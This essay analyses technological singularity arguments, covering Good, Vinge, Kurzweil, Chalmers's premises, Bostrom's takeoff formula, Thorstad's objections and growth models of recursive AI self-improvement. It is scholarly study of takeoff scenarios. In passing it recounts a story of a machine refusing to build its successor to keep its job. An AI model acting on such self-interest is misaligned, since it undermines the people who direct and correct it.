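# How Technological Singularity Arguments Persuade and How They Are Tested

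## What the singularity argument claims and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology begins to change so fast that human life afterwards has little in common with life before. Most people who expect a singularity think machine intelligence will cause it. Roughly, they reason that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, that those machines will be better than people at building machines, and that each generation of machines will therefore build a more capable one, probably in less time than the last. A singularity argument is any argument for a conclusion of this kind.

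The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually by becoming infinite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in the technological case, the function is the rate of progress. Few people who use the word believe that anything will literally become infinite. The name still suggests an abrupt break, but some singularity arguments don't involve one. For example, growth at a steady percentage, like compound interest, stays finite at every date.

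### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of human history through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, which did not mention intelligent machines.

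Von Neumann had separately considered machines that build better machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes his 1949 lectures, in which he said that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata. Above that level, he said, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".

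I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, wrote the version of the argument that nearly everyone quotes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

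This is one paragraph in a long paper, most of which concerns how brains store and recall meaning. Quoted alone, it makes Good sound more certain and more single-minded than the full paper does. Gizmodo points out that people almost always leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good applies the word "unquestionably" only to the step from an ultraintelligent machine to an explosion. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Good also put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

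The paper gives only one brief argument for the step from human-level to superhuman machines. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since there is an easier way of making human brains. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. Later writers, above all the philosopher David Chalmers, had to develop the case much further.

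Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to Good's idea. Vinge recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest citation for *singularity* is a short piece by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. In a longer statement ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or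 after 2030."

To Vinge's credit, the essay also describes what we would see if the singularity were not going to happen. If the brain were a far more powerful computer than most people thought, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. The world would have very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lays out the derivation, which starts from exponential growth in computing. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing capacity that people produce each year will, by the mid-2040s, be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He rejects the early 2030s as the date because he expects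 that the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. A separate forecast, that machines will match human abilities by 2029, has lasted as long.

Neither date has moved much. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), repeats both. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* found the new book slightly vaguer, with the event falling some time in the 2040s, but when Science Friday asked about 2045 in June 2024, Kurzweil answered, "I'm sticking with that prediction." Kurzweil expects a merger in 2045, in which people connect their brains to AI and multiply their own intelligence, which is a different event from the one in Good's paragraph. Human-level AI in 2029 would confirm Kurzweil's first forecast but add little support for the second.

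### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, "the Singularity" had so many meanings that people could agree about it while believing incompatible things. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, it claims that technological change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. Evidence for or against this comes from historical records of prices, speeds and invention dates.

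The **event horizon** version of the argument comes from Vinge. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will become stranger than most science fiction. The strong form adds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because anyone who could predict where it would move could play as well as it did. But a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will beat them, so the example does not show that the future is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge did not keep to the strong claim himself. In his 1993 essay, he calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", but some pages later he forecasts that the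 world beyond it will have extremely high-bandwidth networking.

The **intelligence explosion** school, associated with Good and Yudkowsky, argues that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the argument, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence quickly rises far beyond human ability before reaching a physical limit. Whether this would happen depends on how much extra design ability a given gain in intelligence produces, which neither historical trends nor arguments about predictability can settle.

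Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to forecast the year 2099 assumes that the future beyond superhuman AI is predictable, which contradicts the strong horizon claim. It also assumes that progress will keep to its old pace, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. Yudkowsky called the three mashed together "Singularity paste".

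Who gets credit for the term "singularity" depends on which claim it refers to. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) credits von Neumann with the first use, while Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term. Both attributions are defensible, because von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, concerns acceleration rather than superhuman intelligence. Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

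Mixing the claims does the most harm when evidence for one is used as evidence for another, and Vinge's essay is a clear example. Vinge wrote that computer hardware had improved along an amazingly steady curve for decades and that, "based largely on this trend", superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The curve is evidence of accelerating change in hardware, but Vinge inferred from it the arrival of a superhuman mind, followed by a horizon and a runaway.

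Faster hardware would not by itself produce machines that keep improving themselves. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually suppose, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts. Hardware could improve as predicted without anyone writing intelligent software for it, or superhuman machines could arrive on time and prove poor at designing better ones. Vinge thought a computer as powerful as a brain was probably a precondition for machine intelligence, and the hardware trend helps estimate when that precondition will be met, but it has no bearing on whether the gains would compound.

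The economist Robin Hanson argued in a reply to Chalmers that the belief that human-level AI is near comes less from Good's recursive argument than from extrapolating historical and economic trends, according to Awret's summary in *Introduction* (2012). Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, so it cannot show that one is coming soon.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

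Recursive self-improvement is the feedback process behind the third claim, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. A laboratory whose researchers use this year's model to develop next year's meets this definition, so the process does not require a lone program rewriting itself.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three things the loop can run through, which are improvements in AI software, improvements in chip technology, and the production of more chips. Software has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. An explosion might need only software improvements, both software and chip technology improvements, or all three, and its speed would be very different in each case.

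Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff is sudden, perhaps taking days or months, and may be confined to one project. A soft, or slow, takeoff spreads over years and through the whole economy. Takeoff is distinct from recursive self-improvement, because self-improvement can be slow and a hard takeoff could in principle follow from one large advance that human researchers made by ordinary means.

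Growth can also speed up without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites a model of Hanson's in which computers run copies of scanned human brains and the world economy doubles every few months, although nobody in the model is smarter than a human. Yudkowsky then considers machines that use their intelligence to become more intelligent. If each further gain requires exponentially more effort, the process dies out. If returns stay about where they have been for human civilisation, growth speeds up gradually. If they are much higher, the result is Good's explosion. The blog post *The Singularity* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) describes a position that popular accounts tend to skip, in which machines become more intelligent than people but no recursive explosion follows. The post also separates the explosion from the questions of whether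 such machines would be hostile and whether anyone could prevent them.

In late 2026 these distinctions have practical consequences. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and their leaders speak openly of recursive self-improvement. The loop in Good's paper was hypothetical because its first component did not exist, but part of it now runs daily. The open questions are how much faster research goes, whether one gain makes the next easier, and whether chips, experiments or human judgement limit the rest of the loop. Good reasoned about a machine better than people at everything, whereas today's systems are better at some things and worse at others, so applying his conclusion to them requires a further argument. Companies and governments are deciding how fast and how carefully to proceed, partly on the basis of singularity arguments.

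### Substantive and rhetorical features

An argument can convince people for reasons unrelated to whether its conclusion is true. A feature of a singularity argument is **substantive** if removing it or showing it to be false should lower one's confidence in the conclusion. A feature is **rhetorical** if it raises an audience's confidence without making the conclusion more probable. The working test is to remove the feature and ask whether confidence *should* fall, not just whether it would.

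Removing parts of Good's paragraph shows which ones support its conclusion. Without the statement that designing machines is an intellectual activity, nothing connects a very clever machine with a cleverer successor, and readers should be much less confident in the conclusion. Removing "unquestionably" leaves the reasons unchanged, so a reader who then feels less sure had been relying on Good's tone. The line about the last invention is also rhetorical, because it describes what would follow if the conclusion were true and gives no reason to believe it.

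The test has to be applied to a specific conclusion. If Vinge's hardware trend had been an illusion, confidence in the window from 2005 to 2030 should have dropped sharply, but confidence that superhuman machines would improve themselves should hardly have changed. The trend is therefore substantive for the predicted date but almost irrelevant to whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

Some features of the argument are part evidence and part rhetoric, including Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster. A good record is evidence about the next forecast, but it is weak evidence when that forecast concerns 2045 and the record mostly concerns nearer and smaller things. The figure of 86 percent accuracy is Kurzweil's own, from 2010, and *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. The figure works as rhetoric to the extent that it persuades people who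 would change their minds if they saw the other estimates.

Calling a feature of an argument rhetorical does not imply that it is false or that its author is dishonest. A vivid phrase may be what gets a sound argument read. Critics use rhetoric too. Burden and colleagues report that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity with belief in the Rapture. That comparison does not affect the probability of an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander made a substantive objection, which Awret also summarises: greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design intelligent machines. If Aleksander is right, Good's loop weakens with each turn, and confidence in the explosion should fall whether or not the objection is memorable.

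## The argument laid out as premises

Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine is short enough to write out as a numbered argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion.
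5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to deny, and together they almost imply step 3. They fall short because Good compares the machine with individual people ("any man however clever"), whereas large teams design computers. A machine could outdo every member of a team and still not outdo the team. Apart from this gap, the argument holds for the first round of improvement. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then any machine better than people can design is also better than that one.

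Step 4 does not follow from step 3 without at least four more premises, which Good leaves unstated when he writes "unquestionably". The machine must actually do the design work it is capable of. Its successors must also be able to design better machines. The improvements must not shrink so fast that they add up to little. And each round must be quick enough for the process to count as an "explosion".

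Of these, Good discusses only whether the machine would be willing to design a better one. He recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. Good answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. His answer addresses the machine's motives but gives no reason to expect each round of new equipment to help as much as the last.

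### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rebuilt Good's reasoning so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the premise they reject. He uses three terms. **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. **AI++**, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

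- **Equivalence:** before long, there will be AI.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so these timescales are much more cautious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. The premises and the conclusion all include the qualification "absent defeaters".

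A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as a decision not to build the next machine, and Chalmers thinks these are the most likely to prevent a singularity. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained that allowing for defeaters reduces it to saying that something is true unless something else prevents it. The published definition is narrower than that. If better AI proves too hard to design, that makes one of the premises false rather than counting as a defeater.

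Chalmers says in a footnote that a resource limit could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and that the difference will not matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what to expect. If a lasting shortage of chips or electricity counts as a defeater, it could stop the process permanently and the conclusion would still be true. Restating the conclusion as "there will be superintelligence" therefore omits a substantive condition, that no defeaters occur.

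Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that an emulated brain would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Several philosophers deny that such a system would really think or understand. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that behaves superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

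In a commentary, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolved on almost no planets, anyone able to ask how often it evolves would live on one where it had. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and based the premise mainly on emulation.

That creates some tension with the extension premise, for which Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. So brain emulation, the method that best supports the equivalence premise, does not lead to AI+ on its own. Chalmers replies that emulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method, and that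 machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible already. His reply seems right, and the extension premise requires only a modest improvement on human-level intelligence.

Pigliucci also read the whole argument as an extrapolation from growing computer power. Brown, in *The Singularity, Again*, replied that it rests on what evolution achieved, not on the doubling of computing speed. Brown is right about the equivalence premise, and Chalmers himself warns that hardware trends are a poor guide because software is the bottleneck. But part of the case for the extension premise extrapolates from a trend: new computing products soon become obsolete, so the first human-level AI should too.

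### The step from AI+ to AI++

The amplification premise comes closest to Good's "unquestionably", and Chalmers gives it an argument of its own. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its designer, human or machine, AI₀. Let δ be the margin by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, and count one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another only if the gap is at least δ. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and so on up the line. The argument runs:

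- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- For every n, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist.
- If the sequence continues without end, it will reach AI++.

This is mathematical induction, and it works like a row of dominoes where the first one falls and each one that falls knocks over the next. The inference is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The larger argument, which chains its three premises together, is also valid.

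The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that every AIₙ leads to an AIₙ₊₁. Chalmers supports this claim with the **proportionality thesis**, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Suppose AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. By the thesis, AI₁ can design a system 10% more intelligent than the best that AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

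The thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, increases of 10% per generation reach it in 49 generations. Chalmers supports the separate claim that this happens "soon after" AI+ by assuming that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Gains that shrink

Suppose instead that the first machine improves on its designer by 10%, the second improves on the first by 5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Chalmers mentions this series as a way the thesis might fail. The table compares it with steady gains of 10%, with the original designer's intelligence set at 100.

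| Generation | Steady gains of 10% | Gains that halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

In both columns, every machine designs a better one, and the sequence never ends. Yet in the right-hand column the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Endless improvement therefore does not imply an explosion, so Good's step from "could design even better machines" to an explosion fails as he wrote it.

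Gains can also shrink more slowly. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n, giving gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3% and 2.5% in the first four generations, intelligence has no ceiling. But reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 60 billion billion generations. Even a proof that intelligence could rise without limit would not show that it would rise quickly.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott used a version of this point to call Chalmers's argument unsound, because a series of ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series, since each machine must beat its creator by at least δ. He is right about the logic. With halving gains, the machine that is only 5% better does not count as an AI₂, so the sequence stops after the first machine. But the argument is valid because it includes the premise that gains do not shrink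 below δ, and that premise still needs support.

Chalmers replied to 26 articles, including seven by wholehearted sceptics. He thought only three of those sceptics had engaged his arguments in detail. He called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend. Most of the sceptics had argued about whether machines could match human understanding, or whether brains are computers. Those disputes bear on the equivalence premise, and a sceptic could concede all of them and still reject the intelligence explosion.

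### What would a 10% gain be?

Claims of 10% gains in intelligence presuppose a scale for measuring it. Pigliucci's main complaint about Chalmers's talk was that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, or say what intelligence is. Chalmers's paper does define the three terms, but only by comparison with people and mice, and nobody has worked out how many times more intelligent than a mouse a person is. Hanson similarly objects that "intelligence" in these arguments means little more than "betterness".

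Chalmers replies that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It requires only some ability G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still, and some ability H that people care about and that rises with G. G might be skill at programming and H a particular kind of reasoning. This also answers the philosopher Ned Block's suggestion, reported by Brown, that human intelligence may be a mixed "bag of tricks" that will not explode. One trick would be enough if it amplified itself and others rose with it. Chalmers says it is an open question whether they would. For example, better programming might lead to better science but not to more wisdom.

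However, replacing intelligence with programming skill does not give us a numerical scale. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, that "proportionate" makes sense only if the quantity behaves like an ordinary number, so that one amount can be 1.1 times another. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, the proportionality thesis is meaningless.

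The table's two columns are identical as rankings, since in each one every generation beats the one before it. They differ only in the size of the steps, which produce an explosion in one column and a 21% improvement in the other. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He asks for a scale that fits our intuitions about intelligence, but we formed those intuitions by comparing people with one another, so they are little help in measuring machines far more intelligent than people.

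### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a rate of growth instead of a chain of machines:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom argues that recalcitrance will probably be low and optimization power high. He expects a fast or moderate takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives a fast takeoff as minutes to days and a moderate one as months to years.

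The formula is close to true by definition. Effort (optimization power) divided by the effort required per unit of gain (recalcitrance) equals the gain, just as money spent divided by price equals the number of things bought. The formula is consistent with several patterns of growth, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how both quantities change as the system becomes more intelligent. Suppose optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, as Bostrom expects once AI systems do most of the work of improving themselves. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows by a steady percentage. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves it, growth is singular, meaning that intelligence in the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

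Bostrom illustrates the last case with a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bales and colleagues note that he offers the model only as a heuristic. They also note that he too relies on a kind of proportionality thesis, since each gain in the system's ability has to produce a proportional gain in the effort improving it.

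### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the attack on growth that Chalmers had hoped for. He grants that general intelligence is coherent as an idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence then to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. One of his five reasons for doubt is that growth this fast and sustained is an extraordinary claim, so it should start with a low probability and needs strong evidence. The other four concern how research and technology develop.

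**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research. But chips kept improving exponentially throughout that period because research effort grew faster than productivity fell. Research effort would also grow in an intelligence explosion, so falling productivity does not settle whether one could happen. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already account for falling productivity.

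Bottlenecks limit how much an algorithm can speed up. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs only ten times faster. Building factories and generating electricity are likely candidates for the slow tenth. This is a strong objection to a takeoff in hours or days, but a weaker one to Chalmers's "within decades", which leaves time to work on the bottleneck.

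**Physical limits.** Thorstad notes that the best chips use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing in more of them raises problems of heat and cost. Everyone in this debate accepts that physical limits exist, but the argument depends on how far above human intelligence they lie, and transistor width is little evidence about that. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum.

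**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

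The objection is a good one against anyone who treats hardware as a measure of intelligence, but it also depends on a choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether chess computers improved linearly or exponentially depends on whether we measure chess ability by rating or by odds, and Thorstad gives no more reason for his choice than his opponents do for theirs.

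Thorstad then argues that neither defence of the hypothesis overcomes these doubts. Chalmers's defence of proportionality is only a few sentences long. He suggests that gains of 10% would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to even larger gains. His example is Alan Turing, whose design ability differed only a little from an average person's. Turing still designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

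Thorstad answers that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, as Chalmers's G would allow, does not fix the example, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything and the gap between Turing and an average person was hardly small. This reply succeeds. The Turing example makes the thesis feel familiar, but losing it should barely change anyone's confidence about what happens after many generations of machines.

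Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but modest: the first brain emulations would be easy to improve, AI could absorb more data, and hardware will get better. None of these implies sustained growth. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* thought the easy gains from spare hardware and unread data were one-off events that had probably happened already. Bostrom's other reasons, such as the possibility that a single software insight leads straight to superintelligence, restate the expectation without adding evidence.

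Bostrom's remaining argument appeals to Moore's law. He reasons that if a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling as capacity rises. Thorstad objects that transistor counts do not measure intelligence, and that effort was far from constant, since one doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been rising.

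The objection about transistor counts is sound, but the conclusion about hardware is not. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance is effort per unit of gain, not effort per doubling. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled every two years, growing about three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's inference roughly holds. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold and Thorstad is right. His evidence on chess and weather prediction favours his reading, but only if the scales used to measure performance are the right ones.

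Thorstad also claims more than his reasons support. He writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but says elsewhere that his reasons only place a burden on its defenders. On the growth in computing power that a hyperbolic rise in intelligence would require, his whole argument is "Don't ask", which is rhetoric, like Good's "unquestionably".

### What survives

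Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case, but they partly defend the proportionality thesis. A gain in intelligence might lead to better design indirectly, such as by giving human engineers ideas for a different system, or only after years of trial and error. These allowances make the thesis easier to believe but weaken the claim about speed. If each of the 49 steps took three years, the whole sequence would take almost 150 years, too long to count as "soon after". Bales and colleagues also ask why proportional returns should be more likely than diminishing ones, and Chalmers has little to offer in reply beyond the Turing example.

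The conditional claim still holds. If each generation of machines can produce a successor better by a fixed ratio, and does so enough times, superintelligence follows. The extension premise is also fairly plausible, because it requires only a modest step past human level. The amplification premise is unproven. Thorstad has rebutted most of the arguments its defenders gave for it, but he has not shown that it is false, which would require showing that gains shrink fast enough to stop the process. Whether the premise is true depends on how large successive gains turn out to be, and nobody can settle that by reasoning about what "better" means.

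Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not use the proportionality thesis. Even if machines came close to the limit of what better algorithms can achieve, he argues, they could still run much faster than people and in much greater numbers. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. If each gain in intelligence were half the last, machines might level off 21% above their first designers and still change the world through speed and numbers. That would require fast hardware and cheap copies, but not an intelligence explosion.

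## The mathematics of runaway growth

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about how large each gain in machine intelligence will be compared with the gain before it. Economists and AI researchers usually put that question in the form of a growth law:

dA/dt = kA^p

A simple model of growth in AI capability is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is some measure of how good AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The **growth exponent**, p, determines how the speed changes as A rises. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and A grows exponentially, by a steady percentage each year. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

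Bostrom's formula becomes this law once someone specifies its two quantities. In the cases described earlier, p = 1 gave steady-percentage growth, p = 0 gave linear growth and p = 2 gave singular growth.

### Three curves that start alike

The curves in this table all start at 1 and initially grow at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year. They differ only in p.

| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
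|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 269 | 1,808 | about 1 million |
| 19 | 795 | 13,360 | about 10 trillion |
| 20 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After two years, the outer curves are only about 5% away from the middle one. Measurements of AI progress are nowhere near precise enough to tell the curves apart. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how fast AI algorithms as a whole improve, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year.

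The date when A becomes infinite is very sensitive to p. For these curves, it comes 1/(k(p − 1)) years after the start, which is 40 years if p is 1.05, 20 years if p is 1.1 and 10 years if p is 1.2. A researcher who measures p as 1.1 ± 0.1 can conclude only that A will take at least 10 years to become infinite and may never do so.

Doubling times show how A can become infinite on a particular date. Under this law, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. With p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 16 months and each later one is about 7% shorter, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. With p = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

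Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's labels "foom" for growth that accelerates and "fizzle" for growth that slows down. Despite its name, a fizzle can still involve a lot of growth. The p = 0.9 curve is a fizzle, and after 20 years it has risen a thousandfold and is still growing by 25% a year.

### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models of AI research start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

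dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice some repeat one another's work and all need coordinating, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 50%.

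The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find, an effect Thorstad compared to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, for example, A's percentage growth rate has halved by the time A has risen 16-fold. Jones attributed the steady growth of the real economy to growth in the number of researchers.

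AI changes the calculation because better software supplies more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power yields, and let C be the amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δC^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is constant and can serve as k. The equation then becomes the growth law with **p = 1 + λ − β**. Better software adds λ to the exponent by enlarging the workforce, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas subtracts β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1.

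That ratio is r, the **returns to research**, or the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers like r because they can estimate it while people still do the research. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

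Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use r > 1 as their condition for an explosion driven by software alone. They illustrate it with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two such systems.

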